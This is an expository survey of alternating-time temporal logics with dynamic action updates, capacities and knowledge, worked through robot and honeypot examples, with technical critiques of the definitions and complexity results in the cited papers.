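Granting a disabled action in a variable's state gives the variable the truth value that the action leads to. The goal, an ATL formula, requires that the agent can pass through all the clauses and, at each one, could turn off to a literal whose variable has only the value that makes the literal true. In the example, granting the action that leads to "true" in the states for p₂ and p₄ is enough.

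In the model in Galimullin and colleagues' appendix, some disabled actions in the clause states lead back to the same state. If an update grants one of these actions in the first clause state, the agent can stay there forever and avoid the other clauses. The goal then becomes true even if the formula is unsatisfiable, so the proof fails. The proof works if these disabled actions lead to the next clause instead.

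Galimullin and colleagues suggest that n can limit how much the designer is willing to change the system, but n measures only the length of the update. A very short update with the condition ⊤ affects every state, while changing a single state may need a long condition. Counting the actions an update adds or removes across all agents and states would be a better way to keep changes small.

### How far ATL-D models adaptation

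The paper's abstract, as Galimullin and colleagues published it in July 2026, begins with the requirement that agents should be able to "adapt during their execution". ATL-D can describe changes at a later point in a run. Consider this formula in the salon, before any update:

⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩G(¬warm ∧ [⊤ : right → {robot 2}]⁺⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩X at-Bob)

The formula means that the robots can keep the tank out of the heat for as long as they like and can bring it to Bob in one step whenever robot 2 gets the upgrade. It is true because the robots can stay in the salon by going in opposite directions.

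The safety of an update can also depend on its timing. If robot 1 loses "left" outside Bob's room while the tank is on the balcony, and robot 2 has not had its upgrade, the tank stays in the heat forever. A designer can use ATL-D to check whether an update is safe at every moment or only at some.

However, the change applies only to the part of the formula that follows the update. In the formula above, "always" refers to runs of the original model, where robot 2 never gets the upgrade. At each moment, the formula describes what the robots could do if the upgrade came then. In Strategic Update Logic, by contrast, the graph changes during the run. An ATL-D formula needs a separate update for each successive change, so it can describe only a fixed number of them.

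No agent in the model chooses the updates. A formula can express what the robots could do if robot 2 had the action, but not that robot 2 can obtain it. To let an agent choose the updates, the modeller has to encode in the states which actions are available, as in plain ATL. For robot 2's action "right", this requires six states instead of three, or 24 if the agent can grant the action separately in each place.

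*The Next Level of Long-Term Agent Autonomy* (Grosinger, 2025) proposed *proactive learning*, in which agents acquire knowledge and abilities on their own initiative. Galimullin and colleagues describe ATL-D as a step towards this. They leave for future work the cases where agents decide which actions to learn or unlearn, and where agents grant each other actions or forbid them.

The modeller also has to list every action in advance and specify which state it leads to for each combination of the other agents' actions. This is possible for an upgrade that engineers have already designed. In the atomic swap contract from Galimullin and colleagues' research agenda, for instance, rejecting the swap could be a disabled action that an update grants to both parties. But the modeller cannot list the transitions for a skill that a robot learns if nobody knows the skill's effects beforehand.

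## What agents know about their own and others' actions (2024 to 2026)

If robot 2 gets the action "right", the two robots can take the oxygen tank from the salon to Bob in one step. They have to know that they are in the salon to use this ability, since from the balcony they would have to go left. An agent may also not know what other agents can do. For example, a security team may not know which attacks an intruder has mastered. A strategic logic can describe such cases only if it can express what agents know.

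### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one

*Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) presents alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL), an extension of ATL with a knowledge operator. The formula K_a φ, "agent a knows φ", is true in a state if φ is true in every state that a cannot distinguish from it. For example, K_a φ → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F K_b φ means that if a knows φ, a can ensure that b eventually knows it too. ATEL also has operators for what everyone in a group knows and for common knowledge, which means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on.

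Van der Hoek and Wooldridge found that model checking stays P-complete, but their definition does not require uniform strategies. Jamroga (2003) pointed out in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic* that an agent can then base its strategy on the actual state even when it should be uncertain about that state. In the dark room, the visitor could press red in dark-red and green in dark-green without being able to tell the two states apart. Later versions of ATEL require uniform strategies, which raises the complexity of model checking to Δ2P for agents without memory.

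Even with uniform strategies, an agent can know that a winning strategy exists without knowing which one it is. In both dark states, the visitor has the objective but not the subjective ability to open the door. Under objective ability, K_visitor ⟨⟨visitor⟩⟩F open is therefore true in dark-red, although the visitor doesn't know which strategy will open the door. *Agents That Know How to Play* (Jamroga and van der Hoek, 2004) lets the formula specify what a coalition must know about its strategy.

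### Capacities that play reveals

A tennis player may not know at first whether the opponent is left-handed, but can find out by playing. Ballot, Malvone and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Reasoning under Capacity-constrained Agents*, model such uncertainty in Capacity ATL. A *capacity* is a set of actions. Each agent has one or more possible capacities, secretly takes one at the start and keeps it. In every state, each possible capacity must include at least one available action.

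Agents see the states and their own actions, but not each other's. A capacity is compatible with a history if it allows everything the agent has done so far. Agent a knows that b has capacity c if c is the only capacity of b compatible with any history that looks the same to a. A coalition's strategy must keep each member within one capacity and succeed whatever capacities the other agents have.

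Memory matters here even though everyone sees the whole state. A game with the same structure as an example by Ballot and colleagues has three players: a host, a guesser and a stranger. The stranger can show only heads or only tails, depending on its capacity. At the start, the host can end the game or call a round, in which the guesser and the stranger each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the game is over. Otherwise, it returns to the start. The guesser cannot see the stranger's coin but can work out from the result which side it showed.

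The host wants the game to end with the guesser knowing the stranger's capacity. A host with memory can ensure this by calling one round and then ending the game if it returns to the start. A host without memory cannot, because it must make the same choice at every visit to the start. If it always ends the game, the guesser learns nothing, and if it always calls a round, the sides may never match.

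A nested strategic operator discards this evidence because it lets agents choose new capacities and starts a new history. In an earlier version, *Capacity ATL* (2023), Ballot, Malvone and colleagues instead kept capacities compatible with what agents had already done. They expected this to make model checking harder.

### A decoy that identifies its attacker

The 2024 paper applies Capacity ATL to a honeypot, a decoy system for studying attackers. The attacker has one of three profiles, each with a different set of exploits. We can name each exploit after the profiles that include it: 12, 13, 23, 1 and 3. The defender has two capacities, "real system" and "honeypot", and only a honeypot can fake the success of an exploit.

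The defender wants to identify the profile and let the attacker find a file of mock passwords. Until then, the attacker must not take over the host computer, and at the end must still consider it possible that the system is real. The defender first connects machine 1, which is vulnerable only to exploits 12 and 23. After the attack, the defender disconnects it and connects machine 2, whose service depends on what happened.

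| Exploit on machine 1 | Profiles left | Service on machine 2 | Next exploit and the profile it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 or 2 | service 2 | 13 reveals profile 1, 23 reveals profile 2 |
| 23 | 2 or 3 | service 1 | 12 reveals profile 2, 13 reveals profile 3 |

Exploit 1 can take over the host through service 1, and exploit 3 through service 2. In each row, the defender also protects the host by running the service whose dangerous exploit neither remaining profile has mastered.

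Exploit 13 on service 2 and exploit 12 on service 1 succeed only by chance. The defender fakes their success, so the attacker reaches the passwords either way. The attacker cannot tell a faked success from a lucky one on a real system. Ballot and colleagues conclude that the defender has a winning strategy, but only if the attacker keeps attacking, because an attacker who could wait forever would never reveal a profile.

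### What it costs to check capacities

Perfect recall and partial observation together make ATL model checking undecidable, but model checking for Capacity ATL is decidable. All agents see the states, and capacities never change during a run, so evidence about them only accumulates. Which capacities remain possible depends on which transitions have occurred, not on their order or frequency. Ballot and colleagues prove that agents can win with a bounded summary of the history whenever they can win with all of it.

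The algorithm builds an exponentially larger model whose states include these summaries, then looks for a memoryless uniform strategy in it. This places the problem in NEXPTIME, which is like NP but allows exponentially long solutions and exponential time to check them. The argument works for finding a strategy, but a negated strategic operator requires ruling out every strategy, which a single guess cannot do. For formulas in general, the method therefore gives only the weaker bound of polynomial time with a NEXPTIME oracle.

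In *Strategic Reasoning with Capacity-Constrained Agents and Imperfect Information* (2025), Ballot, Malvone and colleagues also allow agents to see only part of the state. Their logic, CapATEL, has a general knowledge operator, so a formula can express that the defender knows that the attacker knows the defender's capacity. With perfect recall, model checking is undecidable for three or more agents. They therefore limit each agent's memory to what it could observe of the last k states and joint actions.

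Evidence about a capacity may be older than that, so the algorithm adds to each state the set of capacities that remain possible for each agent. The honeypot has seven non-empty sets of attacker profiles and three of defender capacities, so there are up to 21 combinations. Model checking is Δ2P-complete if the number of agents, the number of capacities and k are all fixed. Otherwise, the upper bound is again polynomial time with a NEXPTIME oracle.

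The definition of what agents remember is ambiguous. Two histories look the same to an agent only if it has "the same set of compatible capacity assignments" in both. If these assignments cover every agent's capacities, an agent learns from actions it cannot observe. If they cover only the agent's own capacities, it forgets evidence about others that is more than k states old.

### Choosing a capacity during the run

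CapATEL has two versions of the strategic operator. In the *static* version, each coalition member chooses a capacity at the start. In the *dynamic* version, a member may take any action allowed by a capacity that is still compatible with its earlier actions, so it can specialise during the run. (The formal definition omits the words "still compatible", although the explanation includes them. Without this condition, a coalition could trivially ensure any goal by mixing actions that no capacity allows together.)

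In one example, a server loses the right to update a protected log once it has read unverified data. In its high-integrity capacity, it can read verified data and update the log. In its low-integrity capacity, it can read both verified and unverified data. A client requests either a safety report, which requires a log update, or a performance report, which requires both kinds of data. The server can satisfy the client if it chooses a capacity after seeing the request, but neither capacity works for both requests. The formula "the server can satisfy the client" is therefore true in the dynamic version and false in the static one.

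The static version is more plausible for permanent traits. In another example, two arm-wrestlers are each left-handed or right-handed, and one wins if a strong arm meets a weak one. In the dynamic version, an arm-wrestler who discovers that the opponent is right-handed can ensure a win by becoming left-handed.

The dynamic version is strictly more expressive if agents remember at least two states. It can express the static operator by requiring that one particular choice of capacities remain possible throughout. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Stochastic Abilities* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related logic that assigns the secret capacities at random and expresses how likely a coalition is to achieve its goal.

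### Receiving an action as information

Capacity ATL describes what agents learn from play, but its formulas cannot give an agent a new capacity. ATEL-D, by Galimullin and colleagues, extends ATL-D to partial observation and describes what agents learn when their actions change.

Agents must have the same available actions in states they cannot distinguish. Ågotnes examines this requirement in *Action and Knowledge in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2006). The requirement means that agents always know which actions they have: if has(a, α) is true, so is K_a has(a, α). They may still be unsure about the actions of others.

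Suppose robot 2 cannot distinguish the salon from Bob's room, and an update grants it the action "right" only in the salon. Robot 2 now has different actions in the two places, so it must be able to distinguish them. The recipient of a conditional grant therefore learns whether the condition holds.

In ATEL-D, the update [φ : α → A, B]⁺ grants action α to the agents in A wherever φ is true, and tells the agents in A and B whether φ is true. It changes the observation relation ∼ₐ of each agent a in A or B as follows:

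s ∼′ₐ t if and only if s ∼ₐ t and φ has the same truth value in s and t.

In other words, the update cuts every link between a φ-state and a state where φ is false. The relations of all other agents stay the same. Removals follow the same rule, and they inform agents even if the removal itself fails because it would leave an agent with no action. By choosing A and B, we get updates that are more or less public:

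| Update | Who gets α | Who learns whether φ is true |
|---|---|---|
| private: [φ : α → A, ∅]⁺ | A | A |
| partly public: [φ : α → A, B]⁺ | A | A and B |
| fully public: [φ : α → A, all]⁺ | A | everyone |
| announcement only: [φ : α → ∅, all]⁺ | nobody | everyone |

In a private update, the other agents know that A has learned whether φ is true, but they do not learn the answer. Updates in chess are fully public, since both players see when a pawn becomes a queen or a piece leaves the board. A partly public update could inform the recipient's teammates but not the opposing team.

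The operation in the last row resembles a public announcement in dynamic epistemic logic, but it deletes no states. It also lets everyone learn whether φ is true or false, whereas a standard announcement requires φ to be true.

### The oxygen tank with uncertain robots

In the version of the oxygen-tank example with partial observation, robot 1 can detect the Wi-Fi signal, which is strong only in Bob's room, so it cannot distinguish the salon from the balcony. Robot 2 has a temperature sensor, so it can recognize the warm balcony but cannot distinguish the salon from Bob's room. As before, robot 1 can go left or right and robot 2 can only go left.

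The table shows whether the robots, starting from the salon, have the objective or subjective ability to bring the tank to Bob in one step. For subjective ability, their strategy must also work from every other place that at least one of them considers possible.

| Update | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| none | false | false |
| grant "right" everywhere, inform both | true | false |
| grant it outside Bob's room, inform only robot 2 | true | false |
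| grant it only in the salon, inform only robot 2 | true | false |
| grant it only in the salon, inform both | true | true |
| grant nothing, tell both whether they are in the salon | false | false |

If robot 2 gets "right" everywhere, the condition is ⊤, which is true in every state and so gives the robots no information. Robot 1 still does not know whether to go right, as it should in the salon, or left, as it should on the balcony. If robot 2 gets "right" only outside Bob's room, robot 2 can tell all three places apart, but robot 1 is as uncertain as before.

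The successful update uses a condition that is true only in the salon and informs robot 1 as well:

[¬at-Bob ∧ ¬warm : right → {robot 2}, {robot 1}]⁺⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩X at-Bob

Both robots now know where they are. From the salon they both go right, from the balcony they both go left, and in Bob's room they go in opposite directions so that the tank stays there. The formula is therefore true in all three places, so each robot knows before the update that it would work, even without knowing where it is.

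Galimullin and colleagues also state that before the update, each robot knows that they cannot reach Bob in one step. This claim and their claims that the other grants fail require subjective ability. But their written definition covers only outcomes that start in the actual state, which gives objective ability. Under that definition, granting "right" everywhere is enough in the salon, because the strategy "both go right" is uniform and succeeds from the actual state.

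The claim about what the robots know before the update also fails under that definition. Robot 1 considers it possible that they are on the balcony, where both could go left to reach Bob. Robot 2 considers it possible that they are already in Bob's room, where they could stay. The definition matches the example only if it includes the outcomes from every state that a coalition member cannot distinguish from the actual one.

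The successful update also requires whoever enforces "only in the salon" to detect when the tank is there, which the model leaves out. The update therefore gives the robots a location sensor as well as a new action.

### Checking a formula with updates and knowledge

The usual method for memoryless uniform strategies starts with the innermost strategic operator, guesses a strategy and checks it. In ATEL-D, an update further out may already have changed the available actions and what agents can distinguish. The algorithm therefore labels each subformula with the sequence of updates it stands under, and processes an update before anything in its scope. For the successful update in the oxygen-tank example, it proceeds as follows:

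1. Find the states where the update's condition is true, in this case the salon.
2. Record the effects of the update. Robot 2 gains "right" in the salon, robot 1's link between the salon and the balcony disappears, and so does robot 2's link between the salon and Bob's room.
3. Find the states where at-Bob is true after the update.
4. For ⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩X at-Bob, guess a strategy that uses only the actions now available and is uniform for the new observation relations, and check it as usual.
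5. Mark the original states where the strategic formula is true after the update. The whole formula is true in these states.

To evaluate a knowledge formula K_a φ after updates, the algorithm checks φ in every state still linked to the current one for agent a. If a condition contains strategic operators or further updates, the algorithm handles those first.

Each occurrence of a subformula is in the scope of only one sequence of updates, so the list is no longer than the formula. The algorithm needs polynomially many guesses, each of polynomial size, so model checking is in Δ2P. The problem is Δ2P-complete because it includes ATEL with memoryless uniform strategies. The method also works for subjective ability if step 4 checks the strategy from every state that a coalition member considers possible.

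### Inferring the condition from the new action

In ATEL-D, an agent learns the condition even if it already had the action. Galimullin and colleagues consider an alternative in which agents infer the condition from a change in their own actions. Under this alternative, if robot 2 already had "right" everywhere, a grant restricted to the salon would not change its actions, so it would learn nothing about its location.

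Their formula for this alternative keeps the link between two states if the agent already had the action in both, even if φ is true in only one of them. But it applies this test to every agent the update is supposed to inform, not just to the recipients. In the oxygen-tank example, robot 1 already has "right" everywhere, so it would no longer learn anything from the successful update, and the robots could not reach Bob under subjective ability. The formula also fails for removals. An agent that loses an action only where φ is true should be able to tell the two states apart, but the formula keeps the link because the agent had the action in both states before the update.

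Galimullin and colleagues prefer to inform agents explicitly because this also covers public announcements. Under the alternative, agents that already had an action would learn nothing from an announcement attached to it.

### Asking for a missing skill

Because the robots know in advance which update would help, either could ask an administrator for it. This ability connects the work to proactive learning, which requires agents to work out what they lack. Grosinger relies mainly on formal methods for this reasoning and suggests combining them with machine learning.

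ATEL-D can express that a robot knows a particular update would work, but the formula must contain that update. A robot looking for an update on its own would have to solve the bounded update existence problem, whose complexity for ATEL-D is unknown.

The robots could also ask each other for information. In the salon, robot 1 can rule out Bob's room and robot 2 can rule out the balcony. If they shared this information, they could locate the tank, and granting "right" everywhere would be enough. Galimullin and colleagues suggest adding an operator for distributed knowledge, meaning what a group would know if its members pooled their information, so that formulas can describe how agents work out which actions they lack as a group.
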